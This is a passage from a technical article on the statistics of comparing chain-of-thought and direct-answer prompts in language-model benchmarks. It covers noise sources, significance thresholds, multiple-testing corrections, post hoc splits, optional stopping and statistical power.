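His example is a true-or-false benchmark with one-token answers and evenly spread difficulty at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer it favored, so it always solves a problem it used to solve 70% of the time and always fails one it used to solve 40% of the time. Half the problems now have a true accuracy of 100% and half have 0%. E[σ²] falls from 1/6 to zero, but Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer is therefore still 1/4, but all of it now comes from question sampling, which repeated answers can't reduce.

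The total variance stays the same because the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is μ(1 − μ), which depends only on the overall accuracy μ. But temperature can also change μ. If the true accuracies are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 at a temperature of 1, the average is 66.7%. Three quarters of the problems are above 50%, so the score at a temperature of zero is 75%. Var(x) also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. An evaluator who lowered the temperature to zero would be measuring a different quantity, with more noise that averaging repeated answers can't remove.

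When Ariel and colleagues switched five models from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.7 on MATH-500, the accuracy gains from chain of thought changed by less than a point.

On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, Wang found that answer-sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Wang briefly notes that chain-of-thought answers at low temperature depart from the curve behind the rule of thumb, and calls for more data. Since accuracy fixes the variance of each model's single answers, the departure must come from how often the two models succeed on the same problems. For chain of thought at low temperature, it is therefore safer to calculate the paired standard error from the results than to use the rule of thumb.

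Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in hosted models to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B by comparing one prompt run alone with the same prompt in batches. The output changed from the 58th token onward in a batch of eight copies but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

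When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the reasoning. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the combinations, compared with 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit numbers for single greedy runs, or random sampling with several runs if the budget allows.

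Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, saw similar variation on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They asked GPT-4o each question 100 times at temperature zero. With the standard prompt, the model answered 35 questions correctly in more than half of the attempts but not in all 100.

### Error bars from repeated runs

Some evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and calculate the error bar from the spread of the scores. Every run uses the same problems, so the spread contains no question-sampling noise. If a benchmark suits chain of thought unusually well, every run will overstate the benefit by about the same amount. With ten answers per prompt in the running example, this method would give a standard error of 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the split, while the correct figure for a claim about new problems is 2.4 to 3.1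 points.

Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for confidence intervals of this kind. The spread of a few run scores is also an imprecise measure of answer-sampling noise. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimating that noise from the variation within each question instead reduced the estimate's variance by a factor of about 500.

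Another common mistake is to pool all the answers as if each came from a separate problem. Zhou and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 99 problems with five answers each, matching difficulty to three of their models, and checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy.

| Method | Contains accuracy on new problems | Contains accuracy on these problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-sampling noise only | 12–48% | 91–95% |
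| All answers pooled | 60–72% | Nearly 100% |
| Resampling problems, then answers | 95–96% | 100% |

The pooled interval is wrong whether the result is meant to apply to new problems or only to the existing ones. In the team's real data, it was about half as wide as it should have been in the first case and about twice as wide as necessary in the second.

For a claim about new problems, the evaluator should average the scores of the K answers to each problem with each prompt, subtract one average from the other, and compute the ordinary standard error of those n differences. This standard error includes both kinds of noise. It is the clustered standard error from the previous section, with each problem as a cluster.

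### The Wharton study

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, the same Wharton team, tested eight models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, collecting 25 answers per question and prompt. The direct prompt told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking", and the chain-of-thought prompt added "Think step by step." The default prompt had neither instruction and also left out the usual format instruction. Most answers to it included brief reasoning.

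The table shows the effect of chain of thought compared with the direct prompt. In the last column, a question counts as correct only if all 25 answers were right.

| Model | Average accuracy | All 25 answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 points | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 points |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
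| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | No notable change |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | No notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

The team also used two looser rules, one requiring 90% of the answers to be right and the other 51%. Among the reasoning models, the only notable results were a fall of 7.1 points (a net 14 questions) for Gemini 2.5 Flash under the 90% rule and a rise of 5.6 points (a net 11 questions) for o4-mini under the 51% rule. Chain of thought took 35% to 600% longer than direct answering for models without built-in reasoning, and 20% to 80% longer for those with it.

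With chain of thought, Gemini 2.0 Flash became more accurate on average but less often answered a question correctly on every attempt. The team interprets this as chain of thought helping on hard questions while causing occasional mistakes on easy ones, which could produce both changes. Even rare mistakes lower the score sharply under the strict rule. A model that gets a question right 97% of the time has only a 47% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, and a 5% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. The strict score therefore depends on the number of attempts.

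Each prompt was tested on 198 questions with 25 answers per question, for a total of 4,950 answers. If all of these answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between two prompts would be at most √(2 × 0.25/4,950), or 1.0 points. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points would then be at least 4.4 standard errors, yet the team found that it was not significant.

The way Meincke and colleagues tested the 4.4-point gain probably explains why it was not significant. In their first report, which used the same questions, they compared prompts with paired bootstrap-permutation tests of 5,000 replicates. Such tests treat the question as the unit, so repeated answers make each question's result more precise but don't count as extra questions. If the chain-of-thought study used the same kind of test at the usual 5% level, the gain could be non-significant only if its standard error was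 about 2.2 points or more.

With 25 answers per question, answer-sampling noise alone would give a standard error of at most 1.0 points, compared with the actual 2.2. Since variances add, the choice of questions must account for at least four fifths of the variance. More answers per question would have done little for this comparison, because the effect varied so much between questions. Given the standard error over 198 questions, the true effects on individual questions must have had a standard deviation of at least 28 points.

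The calculation that gives 4.4 sigma overstates the noise for these 198 questions, so GPT-4o-mini almost certainly did better on them with chain of thought than with the direct prompt. The study does not show whether it would also do better on other questions of the same kind.

### Evidence from newer models

All eight models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. At the end of May 2026, Wharton Generative AI Labs' publication list, *Research and Insights*, included no repeat of the study on newer models. The closest equivalent is Ariel and colleagues' test of Qwen4-Max, which used mathematics problems instead of GPQA. They ran 398 MATH-500 problems with eight prompt templates and averaged the results. They computed 95% intervals by resampling the problems, so the intervals do include question-sampling noise.

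| Baseline | Effect of chain of thought | 95% interval | Approximate sigma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requested direct answer | +2.7 points | 1.5 to 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Forced direct answer | +16.0 | 12.5 to 19.5 | 9 |

The 2.7-point effect is smaller than GPT-4o-mini's gain, but the evidence for it is much stronger, partly because there were twice as many problems but mainly because the effect varied less from problem to problem. The intervals imply a standard deviation across problems of about 12 points with the requested baseline and 36 with the forced one. Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of the problems even when asked for only the final answer, so the two prompts produced similar work on most problems.

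## What a three-sigma threshold does

To call Qwen4-Max's 2.7-point gain established and GPT-4o-mini's 4.4-point gain uncertain, an evaluator needs a cut-off in sigma. Many fields use 1.96 sigma. A three-sigma threshold is stricter, and p-values show by how much:

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(|z|))

Here Φ(|z|) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below |z|, and the factor of 2 counts effects in both directions.

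| Sigma | Two-sided p-value | How often luck alone gets this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 time in 3 |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 1 in 20 |
| 2.81 | 0.005 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 1 in 370 |
| 3.64 | 0.00027 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 5 | 0.0000006 | 1 in 1.7 million |

The conversion assumes a normal distribution, so small splits need the exact p-value. In the running example, the exact p-value for all 150 problems is 0.0135, so the effect is significant at the 0.05 level but not at three sigma.

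### Where the number three comes from

The three-sigma rule comes from factory quality control. Walter Shewhart, a physicist working for the Bell telephone system, drew the first control chart in 1924. A worker plots a measurement from each batch and looks for a fault only when a point falls more than three standard errors from the usual average. Shewhart chose three because it acceptably balanced, in practice, the cost of looking for faults that aren't there against the cost of missing real ones. Two-sigma limits would produce a false alarm about every 22 batches in a process with nothing wrong.

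Particle physicists call a three-sigma result "evidence" and reserve "discovery" for five sigma. They usually count only one tail of the distribution, so their p-values are half those in the table. They set the bar high partly because they search for new particles at many possible masses and expect some large bumps by chance. In 2015 the ATLAS experiment at CERN saw an excess of more than three sigma at one mass. The significance fell to about two sigma once the physicists accounted for all the other masses they had searched, and the excess disappeared when more data came in.

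Shewhart and the physicists chose strict limits for people who check data many times. That reason for strictness does not apply to someone who compares two prompts once.

### What a three-sigma result is worth

Bayes' rule gives what a p-value can't, the probability that the effect is real, if the evaluator supplies a prior probability:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the effect is real ÷ chance of the result if there is none)

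If a real effect is just large enough for a 1.96-sigma test to detect it 80% of the time, its true size is 2.8 standard errors, and it will pass a three-sigma threshold only 42% of the time.

| Real effects among 1,000 | Threshold | Real effects detected | False positives | Share of detections that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1.96 sigma | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 500 | 3 sigma | 211 | 1.4 | 99% |
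| 100 | 1.96 sigma | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 100 | 3 sigma | 42 | 2.4 | 95% |

The prior probability of a real effect might be 50% for chain of thought on long calculations and 10% for a slight rewording of the prompt. At 50%, a 1.96-sigma threshold already works fairly well, and most of the additional results that a three-sigma threshold rejects are real effects. At 10%, more than a third of the detections at 1.96 sigma are false.

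These shares cover all results beyond the threshold, including those at four or five sigma. A result that barely reaches the threshold is weaker evidence. The *Bayes factor* is the number by which the data multiply the odds. Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger showed in 2001 that, under fairly general assumptions about the size of real effects, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/(−e × p × ln p). That gives the following upper limits.

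| Exact p-value | Largest Bayes factor | Probability of a real effect, from a 50% prior | From a 10% prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 71% | 21% |
| 0.0135 (the running example) | 6.3 | 86% | 41% |
| 0.005 | 14 | 93% | 61% |
| 0.0027 (three sigma) | 23 | 96% | 72% |

A reader who initially thought a reworded prompt had a 10% chance of helping should still have substantial doubts that it helps after a result of exactly three sigma.

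### The dispute over stricter thresholds

Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors (2018) used calculations like these to support lowering the default threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, which is 2.8 sigma, as *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) reports. They assumed prior odds of about 1 to 10 that an effect is real, as replication studies in psychology suggest. With those odds, at least a third of findings significant at 0.05 would be false, even if every test detected every real effect. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 reduces that minimum to about 5%.

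Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agreed that a single p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence but opposed a new default of 0.005. They objected, among other things, that the replication record gives the proposal only weak support. In a large psychology project, 23 of 47 findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 11 of 45 findings between 0.005 and 0.05. The p-value for that difference is 0.015, which is only "suggestive" by the proposal's standard. Researchers may also have adjusted their analyses until p fell just below 0.05, which would lower the second group's replication rate for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

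They also object that nobody can estimate the prior odds well for science as a whole, and that keeping 80% power at a threshold of 0.005 takes samples about 70% larger, which leaves less money for replications. They would drop the label "statistically significant" and have researchers justify a threshold for each study before collecting data, by weighing the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

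Crane (2017), in *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility*, argued that the benefits of a 0.005 threshold nearly disappear once the calculation includes p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a low enough p-value). *Abandon Statistical Significance* rejects thresholds and proposes treating the p-value as a continuous measure and weighing it with other evidence, such as the plausibility of the mechanism. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) objects that abandoning thresholds would leave decisions to confidence intervals and ad hoc methods.

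For benchmark scores, the case-by-case position seems best. A developer choosing between two prompts that cost the same loses little by picking the wrong one, and can reasonably act on 1.5 sigma. A paper recommending that everyone stop using chain of thought should meet a higher standard. Thresholds are hard to avoid because somebody has to choose a prompt, but the best argument for three sigma in this field is the number of comparisons people make.

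### Many tests at once

If an evaluator runs m independent tests at level α and the prompt makes no difference in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)^m. This is called the *family-wise error rate*, and for 18 tests at 0.05 it is 60%.

The *Bonferroni correction* tests each of m comparisons at 0.05/m instead. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below m × 0.05/m, or 5%. This holds even if the tests are correlated.

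| Tests | Chance of a false positive at 0.05 each | At three sigma each | Bonferroni threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% | 1.96 sigma |
| 5 | 23% | 1.3% | 2.58 |
| 18 | 60% | 4.7% | 2.99 |
| 50 | 92% | 13% | 3.29 |
| 182 | Nearly 100% | 39% | 3.64 |

Three sigma is almost exactly the Bonferroni threshold for 18 tests. An evaluator who tries three prompts against two baselines on three splits has already made 18 comparisons. Lakens and colleagues make a similar point about genomics, where very low thresholds correct for multiple comparisons and keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

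Sture Holm published an improvement on Bonferroni in 1979. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. Suppose k of the effects are really zero. When the procedure first accepts one of these, it can have accepted at most m − k results before it, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values falls that low is at most 5%, so the chance of any false positive is also at most 5%. Holm's method accepts everything that Bonferroni accepts and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, though it is simpler to explain.

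Another approach tolerates some false positives as long as they are a small share of the findings. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, define the *false discovery rate* as the expected share of false positives among reported findings. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure keeps this rate at or below 5%. The evaluator finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, and counts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and many positively correlated ones.

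Suppose ten models give p-values of 0.0004, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.018, 0.04, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80 for the effect of chain of thought.

| Method | Effects accepted |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 for each test | 6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 |
| Holm | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2 |
| Three sigma for each test | 1 |

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey of which models benefit, where one wrong entry in twenty does little harm. Holm's method is better if each of the ten claims has to be reliable individually.

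### 182 tests of chain of thought

Sprague, Yin and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They began with a meta-analysis of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answering, making 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

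When a paper tried several prompts, the team took the best one with chain of thought and the best one without it. This favors whichever side had more prompts. If their errors are independent, the best of five equally good prompts scores on average about 1.2 standard errors above its true accuracy, while a single prompt's score is not inflated this way. Authors may also be more likely to publish comparisons that favor chain of thought.

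Because of these two problems, the team's own experiments are more informative. The team tested 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets with greedy decoding. The averages below cover all 14 models, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 points |
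| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that need more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries. Adding worked examples barely changed which datasets benefited.

The effect on math scores applies to models of that period under a strict baseline, in which direct answers began within the first 60 characters and left almost no room to reason. If the baseline is only a prompt to answer directly, newer models can gain far less from chain of thought, as Qwen4-Max did.

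Sprague and colleagues tested whether the small gains in the last three rows were significant. They ran one test for each of 14 models on each of the 13 datasets in these categories, for a total of 182. They used a paired bootstrap, which keeps each problem's two results together, and set the threshold at 0.05/182, or 0.00027, which is about 3.6 sigma for a two-sided test. Of the 182 tests, 59 (32%) passed. If no effect were real, we would expect an average of 0.05 tests to pass.

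Of the 59 passes, 26 were on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and its harder successor MMLU Pro, though these two datasets accounted for only 28 of the tests. Their pass rate is high partly because they are large. For a model with 80% accuracy on MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error of an effect is 0.34 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so a gain of 1.2 points is enough to pass. MuSR, the benchmark with the murder mysteries, has about 750 questions, so a gain there has to be about 6.5 points. The number of passes therefore depends on benchmark size as well as on where chain of thought helps.

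The 123 results that miss the threshold are weak evidence that chain of thought makes no difference. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive in 182 tests, which is stricter than a survey needs. With 59 results accepted, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept the next one at a p-value of up to 0.016 (60 × 0.05/182), or 2.4 sigma.

The tests could also detect only improvements. On BiGGen Bench, which requires free-form answers, Qwen 2 7B's score fell from 69.9% to 46.2% when it was prompted to plan first. In a test for improvement, that 24-point loss is recorded only as no significant gain.

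### Splits that depend on the answers

To explain the gains on MMLU, Sprague and colleagues sorted its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's chain-of-thought response. They reported that questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. The share ranged from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. About a tenth of the questions fell into this group. For GPT-4o, those questions contributed 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained, so accuracy on them rose by about 23 points, compared with 2 points on the rest.

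This grouping is a problem because the model's own output partly determines which group a question belongs to. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right with each prompt, and the two sets of correct answers are independent. Suppose it also writes an equals sign in 60% of its correct chain-of-thought responses and 20% of its wrong ones, because it tends to set up an equation when it has a method for solving the problem.

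| Group | Questions | Right, direct answer | Right, chain of thought | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equals sign | 40 | 20 (50%) | 30 (75%) | +25 points |
| No equals sign | 60 | 30 (50%) | 20 (33%) | −17 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The split produces a large gain and a large loss from a prompt that has no effect. No significance threshold can fix this, because more data would make both figures more significant. Sprague and colleagues also found the equals sign by training a classifier on part of the MMLU and MMLU Pro results, so they chose the split after seeing where chain of thought had helped.

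Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, classified whole subjects by looking for equals signs only in the questions, so the labels no longer depended on the output. They extended each label to related subjects, for instance from college mathematics to elementary mathematics. This gave 18 reasoning subjects with about 3,200 questions and 39 knowledge subjects with about 10,800.

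| Model | Effect on reasoning subjects | Effect on knowledge subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | +14.9 points | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +17.7 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +5.7 | −1.4 |

The contrast remains, so the equals-sign result was not just an artifact. The same scores also show that a small effect on knowledge questions need not be zero. GPT-4o's gain of 1.6 points is about 3.3 sigma by the unpaired formula and would probably be higher in a paired analysis.

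But most of that gain comes from a single subject. In Hoshino and colleagues' ranking of subjects, GPT-4o gained 14.3 points on Moral Scenarios, which has 895 questions. That accounts for 128 of the net gain of about 169 right answers across all 39 knowledge subjects. The other 38 subjects together gained about 0.4 points, or roughly one sigma. Moving Moral Scenarios to the other group now would be another choice made after seeing the results. But there was already a reason to move it beforehand, because Sprague and colleagues had pointed out that each of its questions combines two separate questions.

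Ranking many splits and reporting the top few causes a related problem. Sprague and colleagues listed the three MMLU subjects on which chain of thought removed the largest share of errors. For Llama 3.1 70B, medical genetics came second, between two mathematics subjects. Its score rose from 93% to 97% on 100 questions, a net gain of four correct answers. Even if no correct answer became wrong, the exact p-value is 0.125, before correcting for the choice of this subject from 57.

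### The best of many prompts

Choosing a prompt after seeing the scores works the same way. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 33 undergraduate thermodynamics questions with 17 prompts, including several kinds of chain of thought. Each prompt was run three times, and average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across prompts.

They estimated a standard deviation of 0.05 for single runs, so a three-run average has a standard error of 0.05/√3, or about 0.03. They write this as σ₃, which means one standard error of an average over three runs but is easy to misread as three sigma. Because the range of 0.18 is well above 0.03, they concluded that prompts matter.

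The highest and lowest of 17 draws from the same normal distribution differ by 3.6 standard deviations on average, so we would expect a range of about 0.11 even if all the prompts were equally good. The observed range of 0.18 is larger, so some prompts probably do differ on these questions, but the evidence is much weaker than a ratio of six to one suggests.

It could be weaker still, because the team measured the variation around each prompt's own average, and fitting 17 averages to 51 runs removes a third of that variation. If the 0.05 doesn't allow for this, the standard error is 0.035 and the expected range is 0.13, which puts 0.18 near the border of significance at the 5% level. These figures cover only the noise from sampling answers to the same 33 questions, on which the best and worst prompts differ by six questions.

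The top-scoring prompt in such a comparison usually looks better than it is. With 17 equally good prompts, the top score is on average 1.8 standard errors too high, or more than 5 points here. In a separate experiment by the same team, a basic prompt that asked the model to answer the question scored 0.52 over ten runs. The best of the 17 prompts scored only 2 points higher, so most of the range comes from prompts that did badly. That 2-point difference is well under one sigma, even without correcting for the choice of the best prompt.

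An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its effect on another. The measurement on the second set is a single test, however many prompts the evaluator tried on the first.

### Adding problems until the result is significant

The running example has 24 problems gained and 9 lost, or 2.6 sigma by McNemar's formula. An evaluator who wants three sigma might add 50 problems and test again. At the same rate, those would include 11 discordant problems, and a split of 8 to 3 or better would bring the total to three sigma. If the prompt makes no difference on the new problems, that happens 11% of the time, compared with the 0.27% false positive rate a three-sigma test is supposed to have. The evaluator can also add another 50 problems if the total still falls short.

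If an evaluator keeps checking the results as data accumulate and stops only when they cross the threshold, each check is another chance for a false positive. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no real effect, checking each up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05. They got a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. A three-sigma threshold slows this down but doesn't prevent it, because an evaluator who continues indefinitely will eventually cross any fixed threshold.

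The simplest remedy is to decide the number of problems beforehand. For evaluators who need to look at results early, Patra and Jha recommend methods built for repeated checking, such as *e-values*. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each discordant problem at even odds. If the prompt makes no difference, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluators look. In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value method with 100 looks gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

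In the running example, a gambler who always stakes 40% of current wealth on chain of thought ends with 1.4²⁴ × 0.6⁹, or about $32. To allow for harm as well as benefit, the gambler has to put half the starting money on the direct answer, which leaves about $16 in total. This is less than the $20 needed at the 5% level, even though the ordinary exact p-value was 0.0135, because a test that can be stopped at any time is somewhat less sensitive.

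A plan written before the run addresses most of these problems. For the running example, it would name the two prompts, the 150 problems, the exact sign test and the threshold. It would make the overall effect the main result and list the three splits as secondary tests under Holm's method. This sets the number of tests in advance, which any correction requires. Researchers can still explore the results afterward and use new problems to test any patterns they find.

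Psychology offers some evidence that advance plans change what researchers report. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of ordinary articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, which would explain part of the gap.

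## Small samples, missed effects and exaggerated ones

A plan written before the run also has to set the number of problems. With too few, the test will probably miss a real effect, and any effect it finds will probably look larger than it is. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Most researchers aim for 80% power.

### How many problems a test needs

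Let δ be the true effect. If an evaluator repeated the comparison on many fresh sets of problems, the observed effects would scatter around δ, typically missing it by one standard error. An observed effect counts as real if it is at least z_threshold standard errors from zero, where z_threshold is 1.96 for the usual 5% test and 3 for a three-sigma test. A true effect of exactly that size would fall short in half of the repetitions, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. This extra distance is z_power:

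δ = (z_threshold + z_power) × SE

The standard error is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the paired difference on one problem. Substituting this and solving for n gives the number of problems:

n = (z_threshold + z_power)² × V/δ²

In the running example, V is 0.21. Detecting a true effect of 10 points with 80% power takes about 165 problems at the 5% level and 310 at three sigma. For a 5-point effect, both numbers quadruple, to about 660 and 1,240.

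For a fixed benchmark, the first formula gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that the test would detect with the chosen power. For the example's 150 problems, this is 10.5 points at the 5% level and 14.4 points at three sigma. For one split of 50 problems with the same variance, it is 18 points at the 5% level and 25 points at three sigma.

The observed effect in the example is 10 points, but the true effect may differ. If it is also 10 points, the chance of reaching three sigma, or the power, is about 37%. Across the 95% interval, which runs from about 3 to 17 points, the power ranges from 1% to 95%. For this reason, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, advise against calculating power from the observed effect. Power calculated that way also only restates the p-value.

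V is the harder input to guess. With one right-or-wrong answer per prompt, V is the share of discordant problems minus δ², so a planner must estimate how many answers the prompt will change. Card and colleagues suggest taking such figures from a trial run on other problems or from earlier published results, and using middling assumptions if neither exists. They also recommend simulation, in which the planner assumes rates of gains and losses, generates thousands of imaginary benchmarks, runs the planned test on each and counts how often it finds an effect in the right direction. Simulation also works for the exact sign test, for which the formula is only approximate.

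In one worked example, two models agree on 90% of items and the new one scores 2 points higher, because it corrects the old model's errors on 6% of items and makes new errors on 4%. A test on 500 items has a power of about 25% to detect this difference, and one on 2,000 items has nearly 80%. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items and the difference were still 2 points, 500 items would be enough for similar power.

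### What different benchmark sizes can detect

When only the total scores are available, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of questions. An observed difference must be at least three times that to reach three sigma.

| Problems | Smallest observed difference at three sigma | True effect detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
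| 20 | 47 points | 61 points |
| 50 | 30 | 38 |
| 100 | 21 | 27 |
| 200 | 15 | 19 |
| 500 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 8.6 |

If the two prompts' results have a correlation of 0.5, a paired analysis divides every figure by about 1.4. The top rows are rough because the normal approximation is unreliable on small benchmarks, as Bowyer and colleagues found. With 20 problems, the exact sign test requires ten gains and no losses, which is a 50-point effect.

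Chandrahas points out that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a benchmark with a few thousand items. By the formula used for the table, a 2-point gap needs 11,250 problems to reach three sigma.

Miller works through two cases at the 5% level with 80% power. In one, V is 1/9 and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. (The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic slip mentioned earlier. The correct value, 1/12, gives 727.) But this case assumes no answer-sampling noise, which is unrealistic for chain of thought. If difficulty is evenly spread and the model answers each question once per prompt, this noise adds 1/3 to V, which raises it to 4/9 and the requirement fourfold to about 3,900 questions.

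Miller's other case includes that noise and fixes the benchmark at 198 questions. Sampling 10 answers per question instead of 1 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

The Wharton study also used 198 questions. Its standard error for GPT-4o-mini was at least 2.2 points, which makes the minimum detectable effect at least 6 points. The model's 4.4-point gain was therefore likely to be non-significant even if it was real.

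### Problems that share a source

These numbers apply to independent problems. For problems in groups of m, the earlier formula for correlated effects multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a group.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well a small pilot predicts this penalty. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues' set of altered grade-school problems, with many variants of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, varied between sets.

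| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

With the pilot's ρ of 0.74, the factor for groups of ten is about 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but on held-out questions it was 3.5 times as large. The ratio was higher than predicted because samples of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, so they overlapped and varied less than independent samples would. A formula that allows for the limited pool predicted a ratio of 3.49.

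A task's source matters less in other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two software repositories provide about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Both results are for single scores, so planning a chain-of-thought comparison would require a pilot run with both prompts.

### How common are underpowered tests?

In 2020, Card and colleagues examined published results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which the best models already scored above 90%. For each test, they estimated the minimum detectable effect when testing a new model against the best one of the time, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

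| Test | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The detectable effects are much smaller than in the earlier table because models with scores this high agree on most items. On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed improvement was still well below what the test could reliably detect. Only an estimated 46% of all the comparisons collected had adequate power.

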